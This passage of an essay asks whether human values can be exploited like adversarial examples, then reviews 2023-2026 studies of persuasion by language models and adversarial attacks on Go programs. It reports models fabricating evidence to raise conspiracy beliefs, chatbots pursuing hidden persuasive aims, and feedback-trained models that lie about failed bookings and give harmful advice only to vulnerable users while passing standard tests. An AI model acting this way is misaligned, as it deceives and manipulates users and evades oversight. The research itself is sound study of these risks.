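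Dai answered that it had changed his mind about how common the bad inputs are. He had pictured human failures as software bugs that appear in rare cases, but now he suspected that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible inputs, with bad behaviour all around it. Salvatore and colleagues measured something similar in an ordinary image classifier.

The analogy shows only that some learned systems fail on unusual inputs, not that human values do. Human vision is also partly learned, yet people resist most of the tiny changes that fool ordinary networks, so some learned systems are much less fragile than others. Whether value judgements are closer to the network or to human vision is an empirical question, and Dai offered no measurements. Christiano accepted that people might fail badly in situations they can't comprehend, and his remaining disagreement with Dai was mainly about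 how much this mattered compared with other work. On the evidence available, Christiano was right that the analogy establishes little more than the weak claim, though Dai had good reason to want the stronger one tested.

### Whether a value can be wrong by its own standard

Another commenter asked what it could mean for values to have adversarial examples. People can check a classifier's label against the picture, but a person's values are the standard that person uses to judge everything else.

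Dai replied that a person's values make sense only in a small range of situations. Outside that range, reactions may be close to random, and it would be odd to treat a random reaction as something the person truly values and try to maximize it. The commenter answered that they would probably feel indifferent between two completely alien situations, and that even a random preference could not be wrong according to the value system it belonged to.

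Dai then argued that some values are more arbitrary than others. He thought that a value with a deep justification, or one learned in childhood about familiar things, has a better claim on a person than a value caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain, and that random reactions to alien situations are more like the latter. He also suggested that people apply their values to mental models of the world, which can be fooled. An ineffective charity, for instance, may work like an adversarial example against whatever part of the mind estimates how much good a donation does.

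Giving to the charity is clearly a mistake, but one of belief, because the donor wants to help people and is wrong about what helps them. The commenter's objection would hold for the values of a machine with a single goal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a robot programmed to make as many paper clips as possible. Its goal is easy to identify, and nothing else in the robot could count against it. But people have many conflicting values. A gambler's love for his children gives him a reason to reject his craving for another bet, without appeal to an outside standard. Dai's position holds to that extent, but it leaves open which value should prevail.

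Someone else later posed a dilemma. If people can never recognize these failures, nobody can hope to fix them. If people can recognize them, then their complete values are already immune, and an AI system with an accurate model of those values would be immune too. The dilemma doesn't account for how long recognition can take. A man might need ten years to recognize that he joined a group for bad reasons, and by then he might have given it all his money. It also assumes that either everyone can recognize a failure or no one can, though some people see through a trick that others never notice.

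### Later versions of the argument

Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that Dai's posts described real and neglected problems, but that he disagreed with Dai about how to solve them. He hoped training could remove these weaknesses from the people who supervise AI systems.

Dai (2025), in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, lists distributional shift and attacks on people by AI, whether intended or not, among the problems he has tried to make clearer to others. The list also includes the possibility that power granted by AI will corrupt people's values or reveal what they already were. If a kind man becomes cruel once nobody can punish him, an observer who sees only the cruelty cannot tell whether his values changed or whether he had been kind only because he feared the consequences.

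Another item on the list is that human morality often results from competition for status, which exaggerates arbitrary parts of what people value. This makes the original argument harder to state, because if ordinary moral values already come from a faulty process, they are a poor baseline for deciding whether AI has corrupted them. In *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, Dai adds that most people lack the raw ability and the philosophical tradition needed to reflect well on their values, and that AI will probably make this worse or not improve it enough. In June 2026, he discussed AI "superpersuasion" on the podcast of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

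None of this is experimental evidence about values. The altered photographs that made people see a different animal are evidence only about vision, though they have come up in later discussion as a sign that people are not fully robust.

### When a changed value counts as a corrupted one

Anyone who fears the corruption of human values needs a way to tell it from ordinary growth in cases like the following three. A woman who has only ever cared about people reads an argument about animal suffering and comes to care about animals for their own sake. A man who prized travel and independence has a daughter, and she now matters more to him than either. A student starts watching a video feed to relax, and after a year it is what she most looks forward to, while friends she used to love seeing feel like an interruption.

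Most people would probably call only the student's change a corruption. The table shows how some possible standards would judge the three cases.

| Standard for corruption | Argument about animals | Becoming a parent | Video feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier self would object | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes |
| The process bypassed reasoning | No | Mostly yes | Mostly yes |
| Idealized reflection would object | Not if the argument is sound | Probably not | Probably yes |

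The earlier self has a great advantage as a judge because the input cannot have influenced it. But it may object to changes that turn out well. Before his daughter was born, the man might have been appalled to learn that he would happily give up travelling. A slave owner who came to oppose slavery might once have been appalled by his later views. Letting the earlier self veto any change would protect bad values as firmly as good ones.

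The earlier self can also miss a gradual change. Suppose that each week the student cares 2% less about her friends than the week before. She might not notice or mind any single step, but after a year only 0.98⁵², or about 35%, of her original concern would remain. She would have objected to that at the start if anyone had told her, so her answer depends on whether she is asked about each week's change or the whole year's.

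In 2014 the philosopher L. A. Paul gave a deeper reason to doubt the earlier self. She described *transformative experiences*, which teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they most care about. Becoming a parent is one of her main examples. A childless man cannot know what having his own child will be like, so he cannot imagine it well enough to judge how much he would value it, and if he objects to it, he doesn't fully know what he is objecting to.

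Paul's argument also makes a person's later approval of a change hard to use as evidence that the change was good. The man is glad he had a daughter, but he judges by preferences he acquired by becoming a father. The student might be equally glad that she found the feed. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. Asking this may help the man decide, but it cannot show whether his new values are better than his old ones, and the student was never offered a comparable choice.

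### Manipulation and bypassed reasoning

Philosophers who study manipulation look at how the change came about instead of asking who would approve of it. On one common view, manipulation bypasses a person's ability to reason. In 1996, Robert Noggle proposed a more precise account, comparing beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. For example, beliefs should fit the evidence, and emotions should draw attention to what matters. A manipulator tries to move another person's levers away from the settings the manipulator believes are ideal for that person. A frightening speech would be manipulative if the speaker knew the danger was trivial, but need not be if the danger was real.

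Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to digital technology in 2019. They define manipulation as a hidden influence on a person's decisions that targets and exploits weaknesses in how they decide. A video feed could fit this definition if it learned from a student's behaviour that she watches longest when she is lonely, and then offered her more videos at those times without her knowledge.

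These accounts explain much of what seems wrong with the feed, but they do not define corrupted values. Noggle's account requires a manipulator who means to lead someone astray. Dai's well-meaning AI system has no such aim, and neither does a company whose product tests select whatever keeps people watching. Susser and colleagues require the influence to be hidden. If the student read a full explanation of the feed and still couldn't stop, the influence would no longer be hidden, but it might still change what she cares about. These accounts therefore apply better to Dai's fear of hostile attackers than to his fear of accidents.

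Whether an influence bypasses reasoning cannot be the whole standard either. Love for a child grows largely through caring for it, with little help from arguments, and hardly anyone thinks this corrupts parents. An argument can also engage a person's reasoning and still lead them somewhere bad. Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns altruists into egoists. It contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, and he knows it would convert him. Before reading it, he would call this brainwashing, and afterwards he would say the book had shown him a more compelling way to live.

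Carlsmith also considers a related test, which he credits to a discussion with the researcher Carl Shulman. The test counts against a method of persuasion if it would have worked whatever its message. An orator who could convince his audience of anything gives them no reason to trust him on any particular point. The test is useful, but it fails to catch Carlsmith's novel, which may work only because of its content. It also counts against love of one's family and home town, since most people would have become attached to different ones if they had grown up elsewhere.

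### When reflection is open to exploits

Idealized reflection gives the most natural verdict in all three cases, partly because "idealized" is vague enough to fit whatever verdict people already expect. Paul's work shows one difficulty. If reflecting on parenthood requires knowing what being a parent is like, the person reflecting may already have a parent's values.

The difficulty is general because reflection consists of taking in facts, arguments and experiences, all of which are inputs. If some inputs corrupt people's values, sound reflection has to avoid them. But deciding which ones to avoid requires a standard for corruption, which reflection was supposed to provide.

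Carlsmith looked for a way out of this circle in 2021. One option is to fix the procedure in advance, for example by giving the person complete information. He imagined that this would turn him into a being with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that compute something Carlsmith has no concepts to understand. It calls his preference for a world of happy puppies a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith cannot tell whether it has seen something precious or lost its way. The result might also depend on the order in which he received the information.

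Another option is to let each person choose how to reflect. But people are often torn about that as well, and they can choose badly. Someone might willingly stare at a pattern that would reprogram them. We can't rule out that choice by saying they wouldn't make it if they had reflected properly, because that assumes the standard for proper reflection that they were trying to find.

A person's later approval of a change in their values does not show that the change was good. Carlsmith points out that anyone able to brainwash him into caring only about paper clips could probably also make him regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. Checking each step of the reflection does not solve this problem, because the check could also be mistaken and would need a check of its own.

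Christiano had encountered the same problem in 2016 when considering unreasonably persuasive arguments. He suggested that something has gone wrong if a person who fully understood how an argument had persuaded them would think they should not have been persuaded. He then imagined an argument that still seems convincing when the person reviews how it convinced them, and again when they review that review. He found it very hard to think of a plausible example that was plainly wrong, and he was not sure that such an argument should count as an exploit.

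His hesitation is reasonable, because a very good argument would seem exactly the same to the person hearing it. The definition of a cognitive exploit has the same gap. It requires the person to understand only how the input works, which takes much less than complete information. But if the input has also changed the judgement the person would use to reject it, the person will approve of it. This may have happened to some of the prisoners who were grateful for thought reform.

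Someone who has not been exposed to the input can provide a partial check. Dai proposed that a powerful AI system should ultimately answer to idealized people, such as simulated humans in a familiar and supportive environment where nobody could manipulate them. Shah thought that in many cases he would trust real people who had to live with a decision more than idealized people reasoning about it from a distance. Isolation protects people from exploits, but it also keeps them from learning things they might need to know, just as the childless man does not know what he would be giving up.

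If people hand the reflection to a machine, they still face the problem of judging its work. In the notes to a 2026 episode of its podcast, Forethought asks whether people could tell if an AI system were better than they are at philosophy, given how hard it is to judge work beyond one's own level. Speed may be a separate limit. Stefan Torges's essay *How long is the long reflection?*, which Forethought published in November 2026, has the subtitle "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." If some changes in values require living through an experience, as Paul's account suggests, a faster adviser cannot replace that experience.

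Comparing many reflections would give better evidence than relying on one. Several groups could consider the same question with the facts and arguments in different orders, and some could leave out material suspected of being an exploit. If nearly all of them reached the same answer, it probably wouldn't depend on happening to encounter one misleading book or conversation. Agreement would still not be proof, because an exploit that worked on everyone would also produce agreement.

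Carlsmith doubts that there is a single correct way to idealize a person, but he expects that almost any sensible version of himself would agree that he should not devote his life to eating bricks or torturing cats. Reflection can rule out mistakes of that kind even if it cannot rank the remaining options. Most ways of reflecting would probably also lead a person to condemn what the feed did to the student, but they might lead to different judgments about the mirrored machines. Carlsmith thinks the person would then have to choose which of their possible selves to trust, because there may be no further fact to discover.

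## What language models have done to people's beliefs (2023 to 2026)

When Dai warned in 2018 that AI systems might argue people out of their values, nobody had measured how much a conversation with a machine could change a person's mind. Researchers can now measure this with language models, the neural networks that run chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the usual experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchange messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and rate the statement again. A comparison group chats about something unrelated. Most of these conversations last about ten minutes, so people are exposed to far less persuasion than in thought reform.

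Huang and Wang's 2023 review found that AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average. Later experiments found much larger effects.

### Conspiracy beliefs, lowered and raised

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of messages. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, but barely changed among people who chatted about something else. The drop was just as large two months later. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and that facts could do little to change them.

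In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that these conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought the AI was human. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to theories about current events in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*.

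The same method can spread conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans name a theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. The first of four experiments used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, which was allowed to lie. It lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for it. The standard version of GPT-4o changed belief about as much as this version in both directions.

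One participant thought there was a 49% chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. This rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. This person's belief moved much further than most, but the pattern was common. In the first experiment, corrections lowered belief by an average of 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it started.

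These conversations were cognitive exploits aimed at belief, because people accepted made-up evidence and rejected it once they learned where it came from. Unlike the Müller-Lyer illusion, the effect was easy to correct. But the researchers corrected everyone immediately, so the study can't show how long the false beliefs would otherwise have lasted.

The model had some advantage when it argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. When the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for one. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. In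 the rest, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context.

Newer models responded very differently when told to promote a theory. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in it by 23.2 points, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. People's protection in these experiments therefore came largely from how a company had trained its model, and much less from their own ability to spot false claims.

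### What makes a model persuasive

The largest experiments on persuasion by language models concern political opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about 9.

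Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training added about 1.6 points. Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had given them different later training.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Like Dezfouli and colleagues in their reward games, they searched using a model in place of people, though a search over twelve options is very small. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open models achieved without it. Llama-3.1-8B, which is small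 enough to run on a laptop, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method added only about 0.6 points for models that companies had already refined heavily.

*Personalization* means adapting the argument to the individual, and many people have feared it would be AI's greatest advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some conditions also personal details such as age, gender and politics. This added 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5, or about 5%. If each person had a separate weakness that showed up in such a profile, personalization should have helped far more. But months of data on someone might give a model more useful information than a short questionnaire can.

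The number of factual claims had the strongest influence on persuasion. Of eight persuasion strategies, providing facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for just instructing the model to be persuasive. Appealing to people's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

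These claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. When instructed to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Making false claims doesn't seem to have increased persuasion, because a model told to fabricate evidence persuaded people no better. It's more likely that accuracy fell because a model runs short of good claims when it has to produce many quickly.

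Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Such a model made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6. If each extra claim adds 0.3 points, the 17 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points.

### Debate champions and fundraisers

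In June 2026, a group with several of the same members published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary volunteers, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

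Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, ordinary volunteers moved opinion by 4.7 points more, the tournament winners by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. The AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They also tested a version of the AI that wrote at a debater's speed and length.

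| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 9.7 |
| AI at human speed | 55 | 92 | about 9.7 |
| AI | 294 | under 1 | about 13.8 |

At human speed, the AI made 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and lost its entire advantage over the coached debaters.

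In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

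The result is striking, but the format suited the AI. Canvassers usually work face to face, where their manner and appearance may help, and here they had to type to strangers. Giving up part of an unexpected £1 is also much easier than signing up for a monthly payment. The experiment shows that AI can change a small choice with real consequences, and that in a text chat it does this better than professionals.

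### Volume of argument or knowledge of minds

An adversarial example exploits the way a particular system works. Language models might be on the way to finding weaknesses of this kind in people if they persuade by working out how each mind operates, but their success is weaker evidence of hidden flaws if it comes from supplying more arguments.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities with a game. One player, the persuader, tries to get another, the target, to choose proposal A over B and C. Nine facts describe the proposals' effects, and the target doesn't know four of them. The target initially prefers C, and would prefer B if it knew all nine facts. It will choose A only if it learns two particular facts of the missing four and not the other two. The persuader therefore has to find out what the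 target knows and wants, then reveal only those two facts.

In the first experiment, the target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully and ignored everything except relevant facts. OpenAI's o3, a model released in April 2025, succeeded in 6% of games when it had to discover what the target knew and wanted, while human persuaders succeeded in 29%. When the screen showed this information from the start, o3 succeeded in 65% of games and people in 22%. The model used the information very well when given it but did not gather it well itself. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts.

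In a second experiment, people played the target and were told to act on assigned preferences. When persuaders couldn't see what the target knew or wanted, o3 succeeded 51% of the time and humans 34%. That gap could be due to chance, since each group had only about 43 games. But o3's rise from 6% to 51% is much too large for chance, and o3 had not become better at planning. The rise may have happened because human targets volunteered information, responded to rhetoric or made mistakes. A third experiment measured people's real opinions, and o3 again did better than human persuaders, most clearly when it could see the target's answers to related questions.

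This finding, the small benefit of personalization, and the effect of slowing the AI down suggest that current models persuade people mainly through the volume of arguments they produce. They don't need detailed information about the individual because much the same arguments work on most people.

Making many claims could still exploit a weakness. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim might add some weight, a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that a person finds convincing, or people might take its length as a sign of a strong case. The third would resemble a supernormal stimulus. The cue works in ordinary life because someone who can cite thirty facts usually knows the subject, but a language model can produce thirty facts on either side of any question.

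Some of the evidence fits that explanation. People could hardly tell when a persuader was wrong. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much they thought the persuader had made things up. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. But people who cannot check facts during a chat might respond this way under any of the three explanations.

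People also differ in how they respond. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from the model. In one group of 44 people, opinions moved by an average of about 4 points out of 100. In another group of 40 people, they moved by about 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted partly back. An average shift can therefore combine large changes in some people with almost none in others. This doesn't prove that there are two kinds of people, because the researchers used a method that sorts any collection of people into groups.

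### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In all these experiments, people had agreed to discuss the topic, and the model argued openly. A hidden exploit would have to work on someone using a chatbot for another purpose. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this over two months of ordinary use.

The researchers built a chatbot, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2, and recruited voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these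 two groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. One open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers estimated that in a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by 1. The margin of error for the covert campaign runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so its true effect on votes could be zero.

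Much of the difference came from a lack of opportunities to discuss basic income. The chatbot raised it in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. This doesn't explain the whole difference, though. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people in the covert group who did see basic income mentioned, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A covert conversation typically had 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an open one.

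For a chatbot, the equivalent of a perturbation budget is the amount of argument it can add before its user becomes suspicious. Arguments within that limit hardly changed people's opinions, though a perturbation within budget can make an image classifier fail completely. Some people still noticed the persuasion, and on average the covert group was slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. The method that worked was a long, open argument, which is expected of ordinary persuasion and hard to reconcile with a hidden trigger.

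Secrecy by itself does not prevent persuasion, though. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid the same users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. Those users' opinions of social media rose by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the effect of the covert campaign, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The chatbot's aim was hidden, but users knew the topic and focused on it.

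Chatbots can also influence people who ask them for advice. In a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues, described in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), chatbots with hidden aims moved people towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. Telling the chatbots to use psychological tactics as well added little to the effect. In their own study, Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing, and gave the model hidden aims in most conditions. Existing methods for detecting manipulative language did not predict how much people's beliefs changed, so a bland recommendation may have more effect than a reply that looks manipulative.

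The covert campaign could also have been stronger. Velez and colleagues refined the chatbot's instructions by checking how often it brought up basic income, but they did not train it on which sentences changed people's minds. Their participants also knew they were in a study. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that any chatbot company could easily shift its users' politics unnoticed, but weaker evidence about what a long search for effective sentences would find.

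### Training on approval

Christiano warned that a company that trains a chatbot to win approval might produce a manipulative one without ever asking for it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on users simulated by other language models. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to be safe, on conversations that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

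Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and rewarded good news. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because they approved of encouragement.

In a further test, only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible answers. This strategy wins the most approval, because giving harmful advice to everyone would displease the other 98%. It is also hard to detect, because standard tests for flattery and toxic language do not include the cues that trigger the behaviour. The trained models scored about as well on these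 tests as the original model.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. It might ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Simulated users are a weak substitute for people. Moore, Goodman and colleagues found that ordinary language models simulating people changed their opinions in unrealistic ways and were too easily swayed by a naive persuader. A chatbot that learns to exploit simulated users may therefore learn tricks that don't work on people. Williams and colleagues did not test their chatbots on real users and acknowledge that doing so could be unethical.

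They point instead to an experiment by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which people judged a model's answers to factual and programming questions. Training the model on human approval made it better at convincing people that its answers were right but no better at the tasks, so they were more likely to accept wrong answers. This confirms the basic mechanism in people, though only for errors of judgement and not for harmful personal advice.

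A related effect appeared outside the laboratory in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained of extreme flattery. The company said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and that this and other changes had weakened an earlier check on flattery. Some chatbot users have also fallen into what Moore, Goodman and colleagues call delusional spirals, but the evidence is observational, so it cannot show how often the chatbot caused the delusion.

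### What changed and for how long

| Target | Change straight afterwards | Change later |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory, lowered (2024) | about 20% | about the same after two months |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory, raised (2026) | 12 to 14 points with GPT-4o | unknown, because researchers corrected it at once |
| Policy opinion, open conversation (2025) | about 9 points | 36% to 42% of the effect left after one month |
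| Policy opinion, open conversation (2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after about ten months |
| Policy opinion, eight weeks of covert argument (2026) | 0.034 standard deviations | not measured |
| Donation to charity (2026) | 21.3 pence out of £1 | no detectable effect after four and a half months |
| Basic values | not measured | not measured |

When language models change people's opinions on policy, most of the change fades, but not all of it. If about 60% of the effect disappeared every month, as it did in the first month of the 2025 study, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months, but the 2026 study found that 14% remained. The two studies used different models and topics, but the comparison suggests that most of the change fades quickly and a small part lasts. Opinions that human persuaders had changed returned almost to where they had been.

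The effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted better, perhaps because the model had answered each person's own reasons for believing the theory. Someone who has learned why a particular piece of evidence is wrong may remember that for months. A general shift in favour of a policy is easier to reverse when the person hears the other side again. Timing may also explain part of the difference, since no one checked the 2024 participants' beliefs after ten months.

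Nobody has tested how months of regular, openly persuasive conversations affect people's beliefs. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues call for such a study because many people now talk to chatbots every day. The covert campaign's effect did not clearly grow from week to week, but most participants saw very few arguments.

None of these experiments measured a change in basic values. Shen and colleagues asked participants about their values, but only to help the chatbot personalize its advice. The policy questions come fairly close, since one statement about basic income was that everyone should be guaranteed enough to live on. But a person can change their mind about that because they have new beliefs about what it would cost or whether people would stop working, while caring about the poor as much as before. A change of belief is the more likely explanation, because the models persuaded people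 mainly with factual claims.

When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI gave no detectably larger share of it. This is an indirect clue that the ten-minute conversation had not made them care more about children in need, since greater concern should have led them to give more. But a £1 decision is a crude measure of what someone cares about and could easily miss a small change.

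## How far a stronger optimizer could go

The persuaders in the earlier experiments and prisons made only a weak search for inputs that would change people. Chinese captors tried one accusation after another, and the chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues trained chose each reply from about a dozen drafts. A stronger optimizer might find inputs that these searches missed, so the results don't show how far anyone could change a person.

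### What a search needs

A searcher needs a measurable goal, many trials, and a target that doesn't change between trials to find an exploit. An image classifier meets all three conditions. The searcher can read the network's confidence in the wrong label and try as often as necessary, and fooling the network does not alter it.

People meet these conditions poorly. The photographs that Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo altered each had 150,528 colour values. Suppose a searcher wants to alter one of these photographs for a particular viewer, without a network as a stand-in, by changing one value at a time and recording the viewer's answers. At two seconds a trial, testing every value once would take about 84 hours, or more than ten days for a volunteer working eight hours a day. That is one step of the search, after which the searcher adjusts the picture slightly and has to test every value again. Forty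 steps would take over a year.

Noisy answers would slow the search further, and changing many values at once would speed it up, but the volunteer changes during the search at either speed. They get tired, learn what to expect and lose interest, as the gull chicks did with the model they saw most often. After a year, the early measurements are out of date.

A search for inputs that change values would be far slower. Someone can name an animal in two seconds, but it might take weeks to find out whether they have come to care about something new. At one trial a month, fifty years would allow only 600. The searcher would also have to infer the person's values from what they say and do. After a successful trial, the searcher couldn't restore the person's old values to check the result or improve on it.

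### Many users, a model or a copy

A company can get round some of these limits by pooling data from many users. If 300,000 people each give one answer, the company gets about two answers per colour value within seconds, and nobody gets tired. Companies already search this way when they run product tests or train chatbots on users' ratings. But these searches work only for things a company can measure in everyone, such as clicks, and they find only weaknesses that people share.

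Suppose each person's sensitivity to a colour value has a part that everyone shares and an individual part that is typically three times as large. Pooling data from many people would average out the individual parts, so the search would find only the shared part. The resulting pattern would affect any one person about 1/√(1² + 3²), or 32%, as strongly as an equally large pattern made for that person alone.

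Trials on a real person are scarce, but a searcher with a predictive model of that person could run millions overnight. With access to the model's internals, the searcher could also compute the effect of every small change at once. Such models exist for narrow tasks, including the reward games and the recognition of animals in photographs. No one has a model that reliably predicts what would change a particular person's values, and training one would require records of many people whose values had changed. A search also tends to exploit the model's errors, which is why some networks that predicted the activity of macaque neurons well could not be used to control it.

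The most powerful option would be a digital copy of someone's brain that responds as they would. The searcher could reset it after every trial, undoing fatigue, learning and even a successful change of values. A thousand copies running a thousand times faster than a real brain would finish the ten-day step in about a third of a second. They could complete a million month-long trials in a month. The searcher could also run each copy for years of simulated time to see whether a change lasted.

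No one has made such a copy of a person. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone does not show how a brain will behave.

### A hidden weakness in Go programs

An attack on a Go program shows what a search can find when it has everything it needs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could see how KataGo's network responded to any position but could not inspect the network's internals.

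An early version of the adversary tricked KataGo into ending games too soon, but only when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all. The researchers blocked that trick with a rule and repeated the search. After about a million training games, the new adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting stronger than any human player. A person playing eight one-hour games a day would need almost 350 years to play that many.

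Amateurs could easily beat the adversary, so its wins against KataGo came from a specific flaw in KataGo rather than general skill at Go. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture.

The weakness had apparently gone unnoticed since KataGo's release in 2019, although many enthusiasts and professionals used the program. Once the search had found it, people could exploit it too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The adversary itself won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other strong programs.

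Later defences made attacks harder but did not stop them. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training, but a new attack still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version. The researchers trained another version through nine rounds of attack and defence, and the last attack won 42% of games against it. They also built a program around a different kind of network, and it lost 78% of games to a retrained attack. In all these games, the defending program searched deeply before each move.

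The defences worked well against fixed attacks. The version that went through nine rounds lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had trained against. But it failed when an attacker trained against it afresh, even though the new attacks mostly used variations of the same ring. Human novices do better because they can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation.

Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence that keeps updating while an attacker searches for weaknesses. People already do this, since they remember being tricked and warn others. The attack on KataGo depended on an opponent that didn't learn from losing. Still, its success is a reason not to assume that a mind has no serious weakness just because it copes well with ordinary situations.

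### Chess bots that expect human mistakes

A group of volunteers has adapted the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero, separately from its main project, to play against people at *odds*. This means that the bots start without one or more of their pieces. A normal chess program chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best replies, so when it is far behind it tends to limit the damage. The odds bots instead choose moves that people are likely to answer with mistakes.

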